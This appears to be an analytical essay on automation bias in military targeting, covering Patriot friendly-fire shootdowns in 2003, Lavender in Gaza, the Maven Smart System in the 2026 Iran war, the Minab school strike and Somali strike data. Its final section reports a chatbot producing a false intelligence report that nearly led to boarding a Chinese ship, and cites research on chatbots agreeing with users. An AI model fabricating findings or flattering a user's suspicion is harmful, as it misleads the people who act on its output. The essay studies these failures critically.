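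In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time it had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

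The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew deciding to fire and then launching, which fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic.

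The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a jet descending towards its airfield met them. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF check failed for two unrelated reasons. Coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its Mode 4 equipment worked, but the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and saw little of the wider air picture.

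Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires contrary evidence, and this crew had very little. A crew that knew it lacked the Mode 1 codes had some reason to discount a missing reply. The jet's path was also changing, and the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules of engagement. The crew relied on a label that deserved less trust, but the Army had taught them to, and they had few means of checking it with their equipment.

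### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi missile site and fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, a Central Command spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to Jeffrey Ding in *Machine Failing*, so a lock was poor evidence that a radar was hostile.

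The Patriot crew's actions are less certain. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an unofficial and unconfirmed account, describes the crew as sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire with the radar and launcher left on automatic. If that is true, nobody was at the console to accept or question the computer's output, and the danger came from leaving the system unattended. Official investigators gave a classification for the two aircraft that Patriot shot down, but not for this one, so this incident is weak evidence about automation bias either way.

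### The F/A-18, 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White was one of two Navy pilots flying back past Karbala to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too, and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

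The agreement between the batteries was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding writes that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like ballistic missiles. Hawley also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. If that explanation is right, the same fault produced both reports. Two analysts who put the same documents through the same language model could likewise mistake a shared error for confirmation.

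Hawley gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put their launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18 with its own seeker.

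According to Central Command's summary, therefore, the centre ordered a launch, while according to Hawley, an officer triggered one by accident. Both versions could describe the same radio message, since Hawley accepts that the order amounted to an order to engage, but they imply different causes. If the officers meant to fire, they committed an error of commission by acting on a false classification. If Hawley is right, they believed the false track, but the shot resulted from confusion about the mode. A clear reminder of the mode might then have saved White even if nobody had doubted the track.

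An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, it concluded, there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that reasoning hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How often a missile alarm would be right

Patriot crews were looking for very rare missile attacks in a crowded sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in 30 days and nine ballistic missile attacks on areas Patriot defended. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile attack.

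Suppose that Patriot detected every real missile but misread one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile, a rate assumed here for illustration. There would be 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18 per cent of alarms would be right. A soldier who hears that the system correctly handles 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft could easily conclude that an alarm is 99.9 per cent certain. That would be a serious mistake, because the reliability of an alarm also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are flying.

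In general, if there are *M* missiles and *S* friendly sorties, and the system detects a share *d* of the missiles and misreads a share *f* of the sorties, then:

Share of alarms that are right = *Md* / (*Md* + *Sf*)

With *M* = 9, *S* = 41,000 and *d* = 1, the result changes steeply with *f*:

| Assumed misreading rate | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
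| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The true rate at which the Patriot computer misidentified aircraft is unknown. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Those two make up 18 per cent of the engagements, but that is not the misidentification rate. (Ding's figure of 25 per cent includes the F-16 incident.) Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The computer may have misidentified more aircraft, since this count leaves out any false alarm that a crew rejected.

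Counting by sortie also understates the number of chances for error. About 60 batteries were deployed, and one flight could pass several of them. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a one-in-a-million fault could be expected to produce a few errors.

The Tornado's label, anti-radiation missile, was even less likely to be right than a ballistic missile label. Iraq had ballistic missiles, though they were rare, but none of the 11 engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile.

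An alarm that is right 18 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on. In 1991 a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and in 2003 commanders worried about chemical warheads. But firing at every alarm would mean attacking 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles, so the crew needs other evidence quickly. A check that cleared nine in ten false alarms and no true ones would raise the share of correct alarms from 18 to 69 per cent, if its errors were independent of the radar's. A second Patriot radar subject to the same interference would not achieve that. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that searches thousands of routine reports for signs of an attack.

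### Trust without question

In 2004 the head of the Army's air-defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had written a paper applying research on automation to air defence, but had failed to persuade the Army to be cautious about automatic mode.

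His team at the Army Research Laboratory described two problems. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, a job people do badly. Crews had also relied on the system without questioning it, which the team called automation bias. Training had encouraged this, because crews rehearsed fixed drills and the Army judged them by whether they completed the steps. They therefore had little practice in working out whether a track made sense. The Army's own board of inquiry made the same criticism, condemning a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

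Hawley argues that human control under these conditions was nominal. Official policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had defined it clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

Hawley was defending a warning he had given years before, but two inquiries supported his account. The British board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. The inquiries were not fully independent, because British and American investigators shared evidence and the Army briefed the Defense Science Board, but nobody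 seems to dispute what the crews were taught.

Kahn and colleagues trace this trust to Army policy by comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems have much the same settings, but the Navy did not share the Army's preference for the automatic ones, and its sailors could identify tracks by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty. Because the technology is so similar, the comparison shows that a service can choose how much authority to give its software.

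It does not show that the Navy's choice was safer. The Navy had shot down an airliner, though the Vincennes crew's mistakes had little to do with distrust of Aegis. The services also had different jobs. Patriot's assigned role in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The same Navy manual also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply, so a Navy crew could have fired on the Tornado too.

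### Software faults and other failures

Ding traces the shootdowns back to how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed Patriot. They followed the same waterfall model that the Navy and RCA had used for Aegis, so users' feedback came late. Hawley told Ding that one early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

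The Scud attack at Dhahran is Ding's clearest example of developers misjudging how soldiers would use the system. Patriot's timing became less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

Ding's strongest evidence on the Tornado comes from the analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training, which is hard to blame on the crew. Ding is less persuasive when he treats Patriot's interpretation of IFF signals as central to all the incidents. The Ministry of Defence summary attributes the Mode 4 failure to the Tornado's own equipment, and the missing Mode 1 codes were a failure of preparation in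 the field. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks in the F/A-18 case would have been hard to discover during development.

Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because operators had so little time and information to override the computer. But expertise might have helped in both cases. The British board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and if Hawley is right about the F/A-18, a tactical director who remembered which mode the system was in would not have given the order that launched the missile. The Army's earlier guidance is also a reason not to put most of the blame on development. Patriot already had automatic mode in 1984, but the Army kept crews away from it until Patriot took on ballistic missiles. The Army later made that mode the default as a matter of policy.

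The Defense Science Board generally attributed the incidents to a complex chain of events and failures, though in many cases it had too little data to establish the exact causes. It identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

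The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the Tornado shootdown, ranging from the classification criteria to the routes that planners gave returning aircraft. It was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and thought that a better air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Training the crew to be more sceptical would have addressed only some of these factors. Without a better way to identify targets, it might also have done harm by making them hesitate over a real missile.

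### What the Army changed

The first precaution, putting launchers on standby, may have contributed to White's death. It gave commanders their second look, but an order to make the launchers ready could then start an automatic engagement. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and that the Army was lucky no more of them came.

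Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. The Army increased oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong.

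Requiring an operator's explicit consent to fire protects friendly aircraft only if the operator has some basis for refusing. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, similarly found that human control over the final decision to fire autonomous weapons would not be enough to protect civilians.

Later evidence suggests the Army's changes only partly worked. The Army Research Laboratory tested more demanding training with an operational Patriot unit and got positive results, but by 2011 the Army had bought extra training equipment without adopting the teaching method Hawley considered most important. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reported after a Patriot test that the system needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors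 like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. He gives no rate for these errors, so it is unclear whether they have become less common.

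## Computer-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one track. Armed forces also use software earlier, to list people and places to attack, when there should be more time to check its output. For example, Israel used Lavender in Gaza, and the United States used the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026. People approved the strikes in both wars, but it is disputed how well they checked what they approved. The dispute is sharpest over a US strike on 28 February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

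### Lavender

Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine disclosed the system in April 2024, citing intelligence officers. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts +972's report that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, so his check could not identify men with no connection to Hamas.

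The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot inspect Lavender or the approval records, so the conflict between the two accounts remains unresolved. No public evidence suggests that Lavender is a language model.

Someone must choose a cut-off score to turn scores into a list of targets, and officers told +972 that the number of suspects changed with where the army set it. Suppose a strict cut-off yields 1,000 names, of which 95 per cent are right. If commanders lower it to add another 2,000 names, of which 80 per cent are right, the list contains 450 wrong names out of 3,000, or 15 per cent. The error rate rises because commanders accepted less certainty, although the software is the same.

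It is therefore unclear whether the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets show automation bias. An officer might approve names that quickly because he believed the scores were nearly always right, which would fit the definition. But an officer who knew about the 10 per cent error rate might do the same because superiors had accepted it, and he would then be carrying out a policy.

### How Maven turns data into a strike

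Maven scores objects and places where Lavender scored people, and much more is public about how it works. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, draws on Palantir's documents and Pentagon demonstrations. For a target that appears during an operation, the sequence is roughly this:

1. Maven collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024.
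2. Computer-vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts review the labels.
3. A user selects a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March that staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

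Fixed sites such as bases are targeted through a slower process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Maven shortens some of these steps, but it is uncertain which. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a longer version of the same analysis, says its description of Maven's structure is partly speculative.

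Maven's computer vision has been unreliable. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. CSIS thinks the system has improved a great deal since. But recognising a building in an image doesn't establish whether soldiers still use it.

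Maven's main attraction is speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. CSIS argues that such gains need not make targeting less rigorous, which is plausible. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, so software that does the gathering could leave far more time for analysis.

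Commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets. In Iran they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, puts the campaign at nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed.

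### What the language model did

Maven's language model during the Iran campaign was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS states that Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model functions up to that point, partly because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Two days before the war began, Anthropic's chief executive confirmed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Pentagon used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A later Anthropic statement repeated the list. The list did not include selecting targets, but it ended with "and more", and the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

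Press accounts differ on Claude's part in targeting. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battles. A source told The Independent that Claude helped staff get through large volumes of intelligence reports and did not decide what to strike. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that users of the combined system could ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance.

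Some of this disagreement is probably about wording. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates. That system is Maven with Claude embedded in it, so software other than Claude may have produced the suggestions. "Target identification" could mean nominating a site for attack or finding every mention of it in a set of reports.

The best-supported tasks are reading, summarising and answering questions about intelligence. These can influence a strike even if the model doesn't explicitly recommend one. An officer reading a model's summary of 40 reports is in much the same position as the captain's adviser on the Vincennes. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.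 Such patterns and interpretations are harder to check than a summary because no single document contains the answer.

No published account shows that Claude processed the record that led to the Minab strike. By contrast, an analyst did use AI to prepare the false report about a Chinese ship that came to light in September. The model in Maven has been changing. President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Claude after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the military has since integrated Grok into Maven.

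### The school in Minab

The missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles. It reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives a higher count of at least 165, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

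The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A New York Times analysis found that a fence separating it from the base went up some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed it as part of the base. Central Command officers used that outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings relayed by Human Rights Watch (2026).

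The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry. Senator Tim Kaine made the same point in a July letter to the defence secretary, but he was drawing on public reporting, so the letter does not confirm it independently (Kaine, 2026).

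Several later checks could have caught the error:

- Military lawyers scrutinise the standing target list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A reviewer who sees something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.
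- Commanders can order a formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is optional, and nobody has established whether it took place.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, according to EconoTimes. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team of ten had shrunk to one, with a handful of posts refilled for the Iran campaign.
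- The databases themselves contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites CNN sources who say senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Cooper said in March that a human always decides "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike". Nothing published since contradicts this. The school at Minab was hit even though a human was in the loop.

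### Two accounts of the cause

Albergotti argued in a March article for Semafor that AI was not to blame. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the analysts who compile target lists were at fault. The analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and public evidence of the school. He argued that software might have done better, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He added that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site selected in advance. Officials had already told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

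In September Bloomberg published a different account, summarised by EconoTimes and based on people involved in the military's internal review. In this account, the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Work on the proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

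Both accounts trace the error to a stale entry, but they differ on what happened next. Semafor's sources say the entry passed through an ordinary human process that failed, while Bloomberg's say it came back to staff as a recommendation, which some of them trusted more than they should have. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, whereas Semafor's spoke within three weeks of the strike, and some of them were describing how the process usually works. Bloomberg's account therefore deserves more weight on whether staff relied too heavily on Maven. But its sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the details that would support a finding of over-reliance, such as how long reviewers spent on each site and which records they opened.

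History supports Semafor's case. Crootof (2026) groups Minab with earlier mistaken US strikes, including one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. Project Maven did not begin until 2017, so US forces could make such errors without it.

CNN's reporting suggests a third possibility. If senior commanders knew the intelligence might be out of date and went ahead because they wanted more targets, they knowingly risked other people's lives rather than trusting the software too much. Staff may have accepted Maven's list too readily while their superiors disregarded warnings about the underlying data.

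An official account could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published one as of 23 October. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. Cohen reports that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed review of satellite images and other intelligence that usually follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years. According to EconoTimes, senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections.

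The software matters less to the legal question. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that a wrong classification cannot make a school a lawful target, no matter how confident someone was in it.

### Wrong data, too little time and undue trust

Discussions of Minab tend to conflate three failures. The database was wrong, reviewers may have had too little time, and they may have trusted Maven too much. Each failure needs a different remedy, and the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

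The database entry was almost certainly wrong. According to the experts Albergotti interviewed, officials would have removed the building from the target list if the entry had identified it as a school. A reviewer who distrusted Maven but checked the same database would have seen the same wrong entry. Five reviews that all rely on one record are not independent checks, just as the two Patriot batteries were not.

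Lack of time is harder to establish. Many of the 1,000 targets fired at in a day had been on lists for years, so officers did not choose them all that day. The time pressure probably came earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, possibly more than analysts could handle.

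If a proper final check, comparing old and new images and searching public sources, takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets in 48 hours requires about 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Ten analysts would have about 14 minutes per target. These illustrative figures suggest that review time depends on staffing as well as on the speed of the war. The US military could assign 42 analysts to the work.

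Volume and weaker review also multiply each other. If *N* is the number of targets, *e* the share with a wrong entry and *c* the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, then:

Expected wrong strikes = *Ne*(1 − *c*)

If 1 per cent of the entries on a list of 500 targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.5. If the list doubles to 1,000 targets and reviewers catch only half of the errors, the expected number rises tenfold, to 5. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

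But haste in February 2026 cannot fully explain why staff missed the school. If they repeatedly revalidated the building after 2019, they also missed it in peacetime, when no one was trying to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

Undue trust has the least public evidence, and it isn't clear what staff trusted. An officer may have assumed that the DIA's record was sound, as officers did long before Maven. Or the officer may have assumed that a site on Maven's list had already passed some further check, because it appeared on a modern screen beside live imagery with a weapon matched to it. Only the second mistake would be automation bias of a kind that Maven introduced, and even that might not meet Jovchevski and colleagues' conditions. Contrary evidence was available in the database's warnings and the school's public listings, but a reviewer with a few minutes for each site may have had no realistic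 chance to look at it.

### Changes after the strike

According to Keating, who cites Bloomberg, Palantir upgraded Maven after the strike so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Public accounts contain no comparable detail about Central Command's review procedures. CNN's sources said the command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it. If so, commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not use those lessons.

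Targeting experts have proposed further checks. One, described in the Los Angeles Times report, would automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would probably have caught the mistake at Minab because it uses a second source of information that the DIA did not control. A tool that only reread the DIA's entry would have confirmed the mistake, and it is unclear how widely Palantir's re-review searches.

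Such checks would still change what people rely on. Staff who know that software has screened every site have less reason to examine the ones it did not flag, which is how an error of omission begins. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong and that staff currently catch five of them. A new tool flags some of the ten, and staff act correctly on every flag:

| Wrong targets the tool flags | Missed if staff stop checking the rest | Missed if staff check the rest as before |
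|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 of 10 | 7 | 3 or 4 |

Without the tool, staff miss five. With a good tool they miss fewer, even if they stop looking at everything else, but with a poor one they miss more unless they keep looking. The last column is also somewhat optimistic, since the errors the tool misses may be the ones people find hardest to spot.

With AI checking, the military relies on the AI check instead, which can be an improvement. To find out whether it is, the military would need to plant known errors in a target list and count how many remain after the check. It would also have to deal with the problem CNN described. The databases already held warnings about old intelligence, and commanders under pressure can bypass a new automatic alert as easily as those warnings.

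### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven generally increases or reduces harm to civilians. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, tried to answer this with older data from Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. This was years before the system included a language model. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, concludes that there is no evidence that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side:

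| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence, because it rests on comparing about nine strikes with 31 or slightly more, and numbers that small could differ this much by chance.

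Shortly before Maven's arrival, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. That alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike. The comparison also does not separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the military keeps this classified. Airwars found no public declaration linking Maven to individual US strikes until February 2024, when US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A stronger study would need a record of which strikes used Maven, or a similar region with the same change in rules but no Maven. Shabibi's narrower conclusion still holds, because a claim that Maven made strikes safer would also need evidence, and the Somali figures provide none.

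Shabibi also describes an October 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was pointing at the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the vehicle's occupants died and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but people judged its occupants to be a threat, and the published account does not explain why. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

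## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

A chatbot's wrong answer led to a near miss in the same war as the mistake at Minab, which began with an old database entry. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation when they found that the claim came from a chatbot and was wrong. Until then, the people acting on the report apparently did not know that AI had helped to produce it, whereas the Aegis and Patriot crews always knew they were looking at a computer's display.

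### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, disclosed the incident for CNN on 18 September. Two summaries of their article, Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), give this sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board. It came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.
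2. The analyst put this information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
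5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the error and stopped.

The account rests on four sources whom CNN did not name, and they did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN at length. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but only two mentioned the boarding party. One of those two and another source said that aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Within a day of publication, Ynet's summary wrongly attributed both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Other outlets also relied on CNN, so their reports add no evidence.

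The remark about war is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more cautious, saying that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. No one knows how China would have responded.

### The chatbot, the prompt and the cargo

CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. Because the material was classified, a model on a classified network seems most likely. A public chatbot has no access to government databases, so the analyst would have had to copy secret intelligence into it, and the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, are cleared only for unclassified data. Companies have marketed models for classified networks since at least May 2024, when Microsoft offered GPT-4 for top-secret networks, subject to accreditation, according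 to Fortune (2024). Whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the two kinds are not necessarily very different.

The analyst's exact prompt is also unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a leading question. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users reinforces users' existing beliefs and gives them false confidence. If the analyst already had a suspicion about the ship, the model could have repeated it as a finding.

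CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model invented the nuclear link. But the model may have misread a real entry, because some pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. It could also have confused two ships. Anyone who opened the sources could have caught an invented link, but catching a misread entry might have required a specialist in nuclear equipment.

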